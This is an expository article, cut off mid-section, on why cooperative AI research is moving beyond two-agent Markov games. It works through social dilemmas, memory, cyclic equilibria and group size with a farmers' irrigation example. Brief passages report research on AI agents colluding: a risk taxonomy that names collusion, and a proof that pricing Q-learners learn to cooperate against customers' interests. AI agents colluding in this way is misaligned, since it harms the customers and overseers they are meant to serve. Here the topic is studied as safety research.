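# Why cooperative AI research is moving from two-agent Markov games to many, diverse agents with hidden state

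## Markov games and the argument for going beyond two agents

Cooperative AI is the study of how agents can improve their joint welfare. In this literature, an agent is anything that observes, chooses actions and has an objective, including programs, robots and people. The problems range from cars merging in traffic to countries preparing for a pandemic.

Much of the theory and many of the experiments in cooperative AI are based on a mathematical model called a Markov game, or stochastic game. In its most common form, two agents act in a world whose state both can see. A growing number of researchers argue that this form cannot represent the settings where cooperation matters, because those settings involve many diverse participants who hide information, goals and reasoning. Judging this argument requires knowing what a Markov game is and which features of the usual form are essential to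 it.

### A Markov game with two farmers

Two farmers draw water from one irrigation channel. At the start of each season the channel is either clear or silted, and each farmer decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to work on the channel or shirk. The channel will be clear next season if at least one works, and silted if both shirk.

| Channel | Both work | One works, one shirks | Both shirk |
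| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 3 each | worker 0, shirker 4 | 1 each |
| Silted | 2 each | worker −1, shirker 3 | 0 each |

Written out in full, a Markov game is a list of objects, G = (N, S, A₁, …, Aₙ, P, R₁, …, Rₙ, γ).

- N is the set of agents, numbered 1 to n. Here n = 2.
- S is the set of states. A state describes everything about the world that bears on what happens next. Here there are two, clear and silted.
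- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i, here work and shirk. A joint action **a** contains one action from each agent, all taken at the same time.
- P(s′ | s, **a**) is the transition function, the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agents take joint action **a** in state s. In the example every such probability is 0 or 1. A storm that silts the channel one year in ten would add chance.
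- Rᵢ(s, **a**) is the reward to agent i, the number that agent i tries to accumulate. Here it is the farmer's own harvest.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward t seasons away counts for γᵗ of its face value.

Neither P nor Rᵢ takes the history as an input. This is the Markov property, which *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes for the single-agent case, where transitions and rewards depend only on the current state and action. Similarly, the channel's condition next season depends only on its condition now and on this season's work, so who shirked five years ago makes no further difference to the silt.

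A policy is a rule, possibly randomized, that maps what an agent knows to its actions. Examples are "always work" and "work when the channel is silted, otherwise toss a coin to decide". Once every agent has a policy, each agent's long-run payoff is the expected value of the sum of γᵗRᵢ over all future seasons.

With γ = 0.9 and a channel that starts clear, two farmers who always work each harvest 3 every season, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. If one always works and the other always shirks, the channel stays clear, and the shirker gets 40 while the worker gets 0. If both always shirk, each gets 1 in the first season and nothing afterwards. So a farmer choosing between these two policies does better by shirking whether the other works (40 rather than 30) or shirks (1 rather than 0), although both would much prefer 30 to 1. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by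 acting selfishly but all would be better off if all cooperated.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Two farmers who always shirk are in a Nash equilibrium. A farmer who cleared the silt alone would give up 1 this season for a gain of at most 1 next season, which counts for only 0.9. (Policies that remember who shirked can support better outcomes, as covered in the discussion of the Markov assumption.) Nash defined the concept in 1950 and showed that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the default solution concept of game theory, but an incomplete account of where agents may end up in the long run.

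The same channel gives three different games, depending on what the farmers want. If one landlord owns both farms and each farmer cares only about the total harvest, their rewards are identical and the game is common-payoff. Each farmer then wants both of them to work. If each cares only about harvesting more than the other, one farmer's gain is the other's loss and the game is zero-sum. In the original version, each farmer wants a large harvest of their own, so their interests partly agree and partly conflict, and the game is mixed-motive. Cooperation is impossible in the zero-sum version because no agreement could benefit both farmers.

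### From Shapley to sequential social dilemmas

The first Markov games left no room for cooperation. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) studied two players with opposed interests, and every step of play had some chance of being the last, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game*. A discount factor has the same effect as that chance of stopping. Shapley proved that such games have an equilibrium in stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. Fink extended the existence result early on to games with many players and arbitrary rewards, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*.

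Machine learning researchers took up the narrower, two-agent version of the Markov game. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from rewards by trial and error, had developed around the Markov decision process, which is a Markov game with one agent. Any other agent had to be treated as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. In 1994, Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* proposed using Markov games instead. It defined them for any number of agents but then considered only two with opposed goals, a restriction that Littman said "makes it impossible to consider important phenomena such as cooperation".

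The zero-sum setting gave Littman a clear definition of the best policy, because an agent in such a game can prepare for the opponent that would hurt it most. He built this worst case into a learning rule, minimax-Q, and compared it with ordinary Q-learning on a simple two-player soccer game played on a four-by-five grid. He then froze each learned policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The two minimax-Q policies still won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games against their challengers, while the two Q-learning policies won none. Q-learning is designed to find policies that always make the same move in the same position, and a defender in this soccer game can block any such attack.

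Planning for the worst case works poorly when motives are mixed. A farmer who prepares for the most damaging neighbour will never risk clearing the channel alone. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls that he expected to deal with general rewards by the next deadline, but after several more papers he concluded that "it's not really clear that the general sum setting can be meaningfully solved". Research retreated to two opposed players because those games were tractable, and it stayed there. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists the advantages of such games: a linear program finds a solution in polynomial time, equilibria are interchangeable, and solutions carry guarantees against the worst case. The paper also sorts publications by keyword, a method it calls a rough proxy, and counts their citations. In machine learning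 and reinforcement learning papers, 10–15% of multi-agent citations were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research.

Researchers studying cooperation had meanwhile worked with an even smaller model, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, and nothing in the world changes between rounds, so it is a Markov game with a single state. Its famous results include the success of tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. The clear-channel row of the farmers' table shows one version of its payoffs.

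Its limits are the starting point of Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. In the prisoner's dilemma "cooperate" is a button. In life it is a long course of conduct that somebody has to learn, and it comes in degrees. So they moved the label from actions to policies. Choose a set of policies that count as cooperative and a separate set that count as defecting, and play them against each other in a Markov game. Write R for each player's long-run payoff when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for a defector facing a cooperator and S for that cooperator. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some state,

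R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R (greed) or P > S (fear).

The farmers qualify, with R = 30, P = 1, T = 40 and S = 0, and they have both greed and fear.

Leibo and colleagues then trained pairs of neural networks on two such games. In Gathering, the players collect apples worth 1 each and can fire a beam. Two hits remove the rival for a while, which earns nothing but leaves all the apples to the shooter. After 40 million steps of training, players had grown aggressive where apples regrew slowly or removal lasted long, and stayed fairly peaceful where apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt one prey, and if both are close by when either touches it, both receive a team reward. Each game is a prisoner's dilemma when reduced to a table of R, P, S and T, but the experimenters found a factor that promoted cooperation in Gathering and discouraged it in Wolfpack, a difference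 the table alone would not predict.

That is good evidence that a one-state matrix can leave out details that determine whether agents cooperate. Both games have only two players, so the result is not evidence about larger groups.

### Four restrictions that often travel together

The phrase "two-agent Markov games" covers four separate restrictions, so critics and defenders of these games often have different ones in mind. The farmers' example has all four.

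| Restriction | The farmers without it | Does a Markov game require it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two agents | Fifty farms share the channel | No, n can be any number |
| A state that everyone sees | The silt lies where only the upstream farmer can see it | Yes, in the standard form |
| Agents that are alike | One farmer has a digger and the other a spade | No, each agent has its own actions and rewards |
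| Known, fixed goals | One farmer may be planning to sell up | In part: the reward functions are fixed, but agents need not know one another's |

The restriction to two agents is separate from the Markov assumption. Kohlberg and Neyman (2015) describe Shapley's model as one in which "each one of n players" chooses an action, and Du and colleagues define it for N agents. Fifty farms on one channel can form a Markov game, even if they have different tools, but a game with that many players is hard to solve.

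In *Stochastic games have a value*, Mertens and Neyman (1982) specify that both players observe the current state. Without that condition, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game, in which each agent receives only its own observations. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a reference work on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, arranges the whole family of models on a grid with two independent axes. One axis relaxes the restrictions on rewards, from a single agent to a shared payoff to arbitrary payoffs, and the other relaxes the assumption about what the agents can see.

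Hidden goals can be modelled as hidden state. Suppose a farmer plans to sell the farm and so no longer cares about next year's silt. A modeller can add this plan to the state and leave the rest of the Markov game unchanged, but the neighbour then no longer sees the whole state.

Researchers relaxed the four restrictions separately. Fink's theorem covers any number of players but assumes that they can see the state. Leibo and colleagues kept two players but let each see only a window reaching 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. By 2023, partial observation was already predominant in research on mixed motives, according to Du and colleagues. The claim that cooperative AI studies fully observed worlds is therefore out of date for that part of the field, though it may still hold elsewhere.

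### The argument

The case for going further has five premises.

1. Many of the settings in which cooperation matters have far more than two participants.
2. These participants differ from one another in abilities, habits and preferences.
3. They hide information and goals from one another.
4. Results from small, fully observed models do not in general carry over to settings of this kind.
5. Usable richer models exist.

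If these claims hold, cooperative AI research should shift from two-agent, fully observed games to models with many different agents and hidden state.

Few people would dispute premises 1 to 3 as descriptions of traffic or trade. Alone, they do little to show that two-agent models are inadequate, because every model leaves things out and an omission isn't necessarily a flaw. A setting can also satisfy one premise without satisfying the others. A fleet of identical self-driving cars has many agents but little diversity, while an arms negotiation may involve only two countries that conceal a great deal from each other. A study of one is a poor guide to the other, so it matters which premises a given setting satisfies.

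The argument depends most on premise 4, and the phrase "in general" makes that premise ambiguous. A single counterexample shows that results do not always carry over. Someone deciding what to study next also needs to know which results fail to carry over, and whether the cause is the number of agents, their differences or the hidden information. Gathering and Wolfpack provide a counterexample for the step from one state to many, but the steps to more agents and to different agents need separate evidence.

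Premise 5 is easy to overlook, but a richer model helps only if researchers can get answers out of it. Du and colleagues point out that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two farmers with two actions each have 4 joint actions, while fifty have about 1.1 quadrillion. If premises 1 to 4 held but premise 5 failed, it would make sense to treat the results of small models with more caution, but researchers would have no better models to use instead.

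### Who has made the case

Most of this argument comes from four agenda documents, which emphasize different points, and no single document presents it in this way.

In December 2020, Dafoe and colleagues wrote that cooperation problems "can involve two, several, or millions of agents". Their example of self-driving cars bears on premises 1 and 3, because a car has to guess what other drivers want and believe, and whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it. But they mainly criticized existing research for studying conflict. Agents have no opportunity to learn cooperation in two-player zero-sum games, and pure conflict is rare among more than two players, since a third usually gives some pair a reason to join forces. They urged more work on common-interest and mixed-motive games, which researchers can study with two agents. They illustrated the skills that cooperation requires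 with simple strategic games, the first of which has two players with two actions each.

Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) focus more on the number of agents in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, a perspective article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that names four challenges. First, cooperation is harder to start and sustain in large collectives, because reciprocity is hard to stabilise among many mostly anonymous participants, and a global commons has no outside authority strong enough to enforce cooperation. Second, human behaviour is complex and varied. Third, environments respond to what the actors do, sometimes abruptly and sometimes after long delays. Fourth, researchers have focused on the end point of cooperation and given little attention to the path there, including how long it takes, where the tipping points are and how well cooperation survives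 a shock.

Barfuss and colleagues find the relevant knowledge split between two fields. Complex systems science has long explained what large populations do, but it usually models them as simple or identical individuals. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn from rewards in a shared environment, handles sophisticated and differing agents, but they write that "little is known" about large collectives from its perspective. This directly supports premises 1 and 2 but is awkward for premise 5. They recommend idealised learning equations in environments with few states rather than ever larger simulations, and their own worked example has two agents.

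*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) approaches the subject from safety and sorts failures by the agents' goals: miscoordination when agents share a goal and still fail, conflict when their goals differ, and collusion when they cooperate where they should compete. Of the seven risk factors it lists for these failures, two closely match the argument. Information asymmetries, or private information, can cause failure even among agents with the same goal, and network effects allow a small change in a few agents to alter the behaviour of the whole group. The report gives reasons both for and against premise 2. It warns of attacks by combinations of different agents, but also of homogeneity, because similar agents can fail together. Software is easy to copy, so a million AI agents might include very few distinct ones.

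Hammond and colleagues acknowledged in February 2025 that groups of advanced AI agents were "still relatively rare", and that those in use often worked under tight control, as in automated warehouses. By June 2026 the outlook had changed somewhat, and the Cooperative AI Foundation, in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, offered grants of up to $1 million each for research on "millions of interacting agents" that many different actors build and deploy. The call covers testbeds, the science of agent networks, infrastructure for identity and reputation, and methods of oversight, with awards expected in autumn 2026. Although it contains no findings, it is good evidence of what funders want to know.

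The agreement among these documents is partly agreement within one circle of researchers. Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo co-wrote the first three, and Lewis Hammond, who signed the funding call as the foundation's research director, co-wrote two.

The funding call also qualifies the argument. The foundation writes that most current examples are teams of agents that a single actor orchestrates. Such a team resembles the two farms under one landlord. It may have many members, but one party chooses their goals and can arrange for them to share what they know, so premise 1 may apply fully while premise 3 applies only weakly. The argument fits agents that have rival owners and information to hide far better, but in June 2026 the foundation described those ecosystems as just beginning to emerge.

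## What the Markov assumption leaves out

In the farmers' game, a policy can respond only to the condition of the channel. If one farmer shirks while the other works, the channel stays clear, just as it would if both had worked, so the neighbour's policy cannot respond to the shirking. This problem arises even with only two agents and no hidden information, because their policies see only the current state.

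The repeated prisoner's dilemma isolates the problem, because it has only one state. These are one common set of payoffs to a player:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

A stationary policy here is a single probability of cooperating, the same in every round. If the partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, which is 1 + q more. The player's current action can't change q later, so cooperating brings no future benefit to offset this difference. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium among stationary policies, whatever the discount factor. At γ = 0.9 it gives each player 10, a third of what each would get if both always cooperated.

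### Adding the last round to the state

The state now records what both players did in the previous round, so it has four values. The game starts as if both had just cooperated. In the table, CD means the player cooperated and the partner defected.

| Policy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
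| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Pavlov | C | D | D | C |

A non-random policy is now a set of four instructions, and tit-for-tat is one of the 16 possible sets. Grim trigger means cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting forever. It needs only one round of memory because the player's own last defection shows that somebody has already defected.

Two grim-trigger players cooperate forever, and each collects 3/(1 − γ). A player who defects gets 5 once. From then on the partner always defects, the best reply is to defect too, and the payoff is 1 per round. Cooperation is an equilibrium if

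3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so γ must be at least 0.5. At γ = 0.4, defecting returns 5.67 and cooperating returns 5, while at γ = 0.6, cooperating returns 7.5 and defecting returns 6.5. If γ is the chance that play continues after each round, a γ of 0.5 means the game lasts two rounds on average. Garrido-Merchán points out that an experimenter who finds defection at 0.4 and cooperation at 0.6 has measured this threshold and learned nothing about the learning algorithm.

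Tit-for-tat punishes less, so it sustains cooperation only if players are more patient. Its partner can defect for 5, accept 0 during the retaliation, and start again. This alternation is worth 5/(1 − γ²), which beats steady cooperation until γ reaches 2/3. Above 2/3, tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium with itself, but it still handles mistakes badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by mistake and the other retaliates, they fall into the same alternation, worth 26.3 to the wronged player at γ = 0.9. The wronged player would do better to let the mistake pass, which would restore cooperation, worth 30. Tit-for-tat is generally not subgame perfect, meaning that it does not prescribe a best reply after every possible history. Grim trigger is subgame perfect here, but it never returns to cooperation after a mistake.

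The farmers can use the same device. If both remember the last season and follow grim trigger at γ = 0.9, working is worth 30 to each. A farmer who shirks gets 4 at once, 1 in the last clear season (0.9 after discounting) and nothing once the channel silts up, for a total of 4.9. Working together is therefore an equilibrium, which it was not when the farmers looked only at the silt.

Memory also makes many other equilibria possible, and always defecting remains one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry describes a "folk theorem" that the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium for every rate of mutual cooperation between 0 and 1. We can therefore infer very little about whether two agents with memory cooperate from the fact that they have reached an equilibrium. Some of the equilibria are also very unequal. Garrido-Merchán calculates that, if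 the players are patient enough, one can average 4.3 per round while the other averages 1.01.

### What it costs to remember

A defender of Markov games can fairly reply that the Markov property alone excludes nothing, because the state can contain anything. If a modeller puts the whole history of play into the state, every policy that depends on the past becomes a policy that depends on the state. Garrido-Merchán presents this as a formal proposition, in which the state is the list of all past joint actions and each round adds an entry, and calls it a tautology.

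A Markov game can represent the influence of past play by recording it in the state, but the number of possible states can become very large. One round of two-action play among n agents has 2ⁿ possible outcomes, so a state that records the last m rounds has 2^(nm) possible values.

| Agents | Rounds remembered | States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,073,741,824 |

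A program that learns a separate value for each state has to visit every state, which is easy with 16 but infeasible with a billion. Including a physical condition such as the silt multiplies the number of states further.

The count is an upper limit, though, because a policy rarely needs the full record. If ten agents track only how many of them cooperated, each round has 11 possible outcomes instead of 1,024, and three rounds need 1,331 states. But a tally does not show who defected, so agents cannot retaliate against the defector alone, which becomes important for reciprocity in larger groups. Neural networks with memory learn their own summary of the past. How much history the state must include therefore depends on how much detail the agents need in order to cooperate, which cannot be determined in advance by counting possible histories. All of this also assumes that every agent sees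 what the others did.

Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, studied policies that use only the current state and at most the last K rounds, with any number of agents. They proved that when all the other agents use such policies, an agent gains nothing from a longer memory, because the others' next moves don't depend on anything older. Some non-random policy with the same K is a best response, even among policies that remember everything. If the others' memories differ in length, matching the longest is enough.

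Zhu and Lin also proved that for every K there is a Nash equilibrium in which everyone uses K rounds of memory, possibly with random choices, and that agents with longer memories can reproduce the payoffs of any equilibrium with shorter ones. These results are reassuring for anyone who has to cut the history short, but they don't guarantee cooperation, because two players who always defect are in such an equilibrium for every K.

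Zhu and Lin describe grim trigger as "definitely not constant-memory", although the table above lists it with a memory of one round. These are two slightly different versions of the rule. Under the strict version, a player checks every past round for a defection. Under the one-round version, two players who have stopped cooperating will resume if both happen to cooperate in the same round, by accident or as an experiment. If that never happens, the two versions produce identical play.

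The reassuring results also require the agent to know the other agents' policies. Suppose the partner draws its policy at random from a known list before play begins and then keeps to it. Every past move is evidence about which policy the partner drew, so the best response may depend on more than any fixed number of past rounds. Zhu and Lin proved that finding this response is as hard as solving a one-agent problem in which a hidden setting, chosen at the start, determines the rules. The exact difficulty of such problems is unknown. Researchers commonly conjecture that they are about as hard as one-agent problems with hidden state in general, and no algorithm can solve all of those optimally over an unlimited horizon.

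Entrants in prisoner's dilemma tournaments have faced this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a program called Adaptive Pavlov, which played tit-for-tat for six rounds to identify its opponent and then switched to the best reply. It could not distinguish an unconditional cooperator from another tit-for-tat player this way, because neither ever defects first. Defecting earlier would have told them apart but would have permanently ended cooperation with grim trigger. The designer bet that few unconditional cooperators would enter, and won. Plain tit-for-tat, which had won both of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's original tournaments, came fourteenth out of fifty.

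### Equal values, different behaviour

Adding memory changes which policies an agent can express, but the agent still has to find a good one. Much of reinforcement learning does this through action values, or Q-values. An action's Q-value in a given state is the long-run payoff from taking that action and then following a given policy. A single agent can choose the action with the highest Q-value. In two-player zero-sum games, an agent can choose by a minimax calculation on the Q-values, as Littman's minimax-Q does. In 2005, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman proved in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* that no rule for choosing actions from Q-values alone works in all mixed-motive games.

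Their example has two players and two states. Only player 1 acts in state 1, and only player 2 acts in state 2. The acting player can "keep", which stays in the current state, or "send", which moves to the other one. The discount factor is 0.75.

| Move | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 |
| Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 |

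If player 1 always sends, player 2 does best by sending too. But then player 1 prefers to keep, which makes player 2 prefer to keep, which makes player 1 prefer to send again. So no pair of non-random stationary policies is stable. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 sends with probability 5/12. At these probabilities, each player leaves the other indifferent between the two moves.

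At that equilibrium, keeping and sending are each worth 4 to player 1 in state 1. A tie like this cannot tell player 1 how often to send. Nor do the rest of the action values help, as a small change to the game shows. Raise player 1's reward for sending from 0 to 0.25, and player 1's reward when player 2 keeps from 3 to 3.25. In the new equilibrium, every action value is the same as before:

| At equilibrium | Original game | Altered game |
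| --- | --- | --- |
| Value to player 1 of keeping, sending | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Value to player 1 when player 2 keeps, sends | 7, 3 | 7, 3 |
| Value to player 2 of keeping, sending | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Value to player 2 when player 1 keeps, sends | 4, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Probability that player 2 sends | 5/12 | 1/2 |

Both games have the same action values, so an algorithm that computes policies from those values alone would give the same answer for both and must be wrong in at least one. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that every game of this type has a counterpart with the same action values but a different correct policy.

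These games still have stationary equilibria, as Fink showed, although computing them is hard in general. Zinkevich and colleagues also note that an algorithm might avoid the problem by storing the value of each state alongside the action values. That would work for the two games above, because state 2 is worth 5.33 to player 1 in the original game and 5 in the altered one.

They proposed looking for a different kind of solution, the cyclic equilibrium, in which the players cycle through a fixed sequence of policies regardless of what anyone has done. They tested value iteration, the standard method of repeatedly recalculating values, on randomly generated two-player games with simultaneous moves. One version reached a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time. In 26% of the games with ten states and three actions, no version they tried reached a stationary equilibrium. A cyclic policy also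 depends on something outside the original state, but this is only the current position in the cycle, which takes far less memory to store than a history.

*Cyclic Markov Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, 1997) examines a three-person game whose only equilibria are cyclic. Unlike two-person games of a similar type, it has no stationary equilibrium, not even an approximate one. Fink's theorem guarantees a stationary equilibrium when rewards are discounted, so the example must add up rewards in some other way. It is still an early sign that results about two players can fail with three.

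### Partners who learn

Several of the calculations above treated the partner's policy as fixed. That assumption turns a game into an ordinary one-agent decision problem. If the others follow known stationary policies, an agent can average over what they will do:

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, **a**₋ᵢ) · π₋ᵢ(**a**₋ᵢ | s),

where **a**₋ᵢ stands for the others' actions, π₋ᵢ for the probability that they take them, and the sum runs over everything they might do. The same averaging gives the agent's expected rewards. What remains is a Markov decision process, and its optimal policy is the best response to those partners. If the partners have memories, their memories go into the state.

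Garrido-Merchán works through an example with a tit-for-tat partner at γ = 0.6. The state is the partner's next move, which copies the agent's last move, so there are two states. When the partner is about to cooperate, the state is worth 7.81 and the best move is to defect. When the partner is about to defect, it is worth 4.69 and the best move is to cooperate. This is the alternation described earlier, and a standard one-agent algorithm finds it without any game theory.

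Now suppose the partner is also learning and, after losing every other round, switches to always defecting. The agent's table still shows 7.81, but the agent actually gets 1.56 if it goes on alternating, and it could get 2.5 by always defecting. It will eventually correct its estimates, but by then the partner may have changed again. This problem is called non-stationarity, because the rules of the agent's one-agent problem change while the agent is learning them. The usual proof that Q-learning converges then no longer applies. Old experience also becomes misleading, because the agent gathered it with partners who have since changed.

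In principle, the defender's reply also works for a partner that learns. Such a partner has a large memory, so a modeller could make the rules constant again by adding everything it has learned to the state. For a neural network, that means adding all of its weights. But the agent would also have to see them, and a partner's memory is usually hidden.

Agents that learn alongside each other can still come to cooperate. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved that two Q-learners with one round of memory can move from always defecting to Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates whenever both players made the same move last time. They were interested in pricing software, where cooperation between sellers means higher prices for customers. They noted that without memory, such learners have no cooperative equilibrium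 to find.

The proof follows the learners through three phases. They begin by defecting, but with optimistic estimates of what cooperation would bring. As they keep defecting, the value they assign to defecting after mutual defection falls until cooperating looks better, and both switch. They then alternate for a while between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which lowers the value they assign to defecting after mutual cooperation. Once that value has fallen far enough, they cooperate from then on. In simulations with small learning steps and little random exploration, they usually reached this lasting cooperation, but when they explored 20% of the time they never did.

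The learners and the payoffs both limit what follows from this. The learners are copies that share a single table of values, so both change strategy in the same round. A learner that switched to cooperation while the other still defected would get a payoff of 0. Bertrand and colleagues call the shared table their major limitation, although they cite simulations in which separate learners also cooperated most of the time. Pavlov punishes a defection with just one round of mutual defection, so with these payoffs a player who defects gains 5 − 3 = 2 now and loses 3 − 1 = 2 a round later. The discount factor would have to exceed 1 for that loss to deter defection, so Pavlov is never an equilibrium in this version of the dilemma.

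## How incentives to cooperate change when a third agent joins

Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and Pavlov all respond to what a single partner did. With three agents, an agent that reciprocates has to choose whose behaviour to respond to, and its response may harm others that cooperated.

### What two players can take for granted

In a two-player zero-sum game, the most that a player can guarantee itself equals the least to which its opponent can hold it. Both players can expect this payoff, called the minimax value, from skilled play. Adding a third player removes that certainty, even if the payoffs still sum to zero. For example, any prisoner's dilemma becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a bank that makes no decisions and pays out whatever the two players win. The two players still face the same dilemma.

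The minimax value also matters for cooperation because it measures how severely one player can punish another. Munoz de Cote and Littman call it the security value in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*. A player can guarantee this value by playing a defensive strategy, and an attacking opponent can push the player's payoff down to it but no further.

Punishing an agent can be harder for two others than for one, because they may need to coordinate in secret. Suppose a thief takes water every night from either the upper or the lower gate of a channel. He gets 0 if two farmers are both waiting at the gate he chooses, and 1 otherwise. If the farmers secretly toss one coin and both follow it, they catch him half the time and hold him to an average of 0.5. If each farmer tosses a separate coin, they are both at his gate only a quarter of the time, and he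 averages 0.75. No other way of choosing independently does better. The most the thief can guarantee himself is 0.5, and the farmers can hold him to that only if they share a secret.

When a game has only two players and both can see the outcome, a player whose partner defects knows who did it and can respond by withdrawing cooperation without hurting anyone else.

### A public good shared by two or by a hundred

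In a public-goods game, each agent decides whether to contribute to something that benefits everyone. Suppose each of n farmers has one unit of labour to keep or contribute to a shared channel. The channel produces value equal to 1.6 times the total contribution, which all n farmers share equally. Compared with a season in which nobody contributes, if k farmers contribute, each contributor gains 1.6k/n − 1 and everyone else gains 1.6k/n.

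| Farmers | Gain to each if all contribute | Net cost of contributing | Loss to each other farmer if one withholds | Chance of a season without accidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.467 | 0.533 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.984 | 0.016 | 0.37 |

The last column applies when a farmer who means to contribute fails to do so one time in a hundred and the others cannot tell an accidental failure from a deliberate one.

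The benefit of full cooperation is the same at every group size, but the loss one farmer can inflict by retaliating shrinks quickly as the group grows. In a pair, a farmer who withholds once gains 0.2 and loses 0.8 if the other retaliates for one season. With three farmers, the gain is 0.467 and the loss from one retaliator is still slightly larger, at 0.533. With four, the gain is 0.6 and the loss is only 0.4. In a group of a hundred, one farmer would have to retaliate for 62 seasons to cancel the gain from withholding once, and each of the 98 bystanders would lose as much as the farmer being punished.

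The farmers can do better by retaliating together. Under a group version of grim trigger, everyone contributes until somebody withholds, and then nobody contributes again. A farmer who withholds gains 1 − 1.6/n once and loses 0.6 in every later season, so cooperation is an equilibrium if

0.6γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 1 − 1.6/n.

Accidents make the condition stricter because they can end cooperation at any time, which lowers the value of future cooperation and weakens the threat of losing it. In the formula, γ × 0.99ⁿ replaces γ.

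| Farmers | Lowest γ without accidents | Lowest γ with accidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.62 | none is high enough |

Without accidents, the γ required for cooperation never exceeds 0.625, however large the group. So the growing temptation to free-ride is only a modest obstacle if everyone sees every lapse and nobody makes mistakes. With accidents, cooperation under grim trigger lasts about 50 seasons on average in a pair and fewer than two in a group of a hundred. If accidents happen and there are more than 48 farmers, grim trigger is not an equilibrium, however patient the farmers are.

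A more forgiving rule helps. Suppose a hundred farmers keep cooperating unless more than two contributions go missing in the same season. Cooperation is then an equilibrium if γ is at least 0.97. The farmers have to be this patient because withholding on purpose usually goes unpunished. It ends cooperation only if at least two others fail to contribute by accident in the same season. Even under this rule, three or more accidents coincide in about 8% of seasons, so cooperation lasts about 13 seasons on average.

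Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson found a similar conflict between strictness and tolerance in *The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups* (1988). They asked whether natural selection would favour reciprocity in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with many players, where a reciprocator keeps cooperating as long as enough of the others cooperated in the previous round. They found that as groups grow, reciprocity can evolve only under extremely restrictive conditions.

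Suppose one individual in ten is a strict reciprocator, who cooperates only if everyone else does, and groups form at random. In a pair, a reciprocator has a 10% chance of meeting another. In a group of ten, the chance that all nine others are reciprocators is one in a billion, so strict reciprocity almost never gets started. Tolerant reciprocators can get started more easily, but defectors then exploit them. This analysis applies to traits that begin rare and must spread by their own success. A designer can avoid the starting problem by giving every agent the same policy, but accidental defections remain a problem.

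### The folk theorem and the cost of finding an equilibrium

The folk theorem gives more reason for optimism about large groups, because it holds for any number of players. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) explains how it works. Each player has a minmax payoff, the lowest payoff to which all the others can hold that player. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any average payoffs that they can reach by cycling through joint actions, as long as each player gets at least their minmax payoff. They follow the cycle under the threat that if anyone departs from it, the others will hold that player to their minmax payoff forever.

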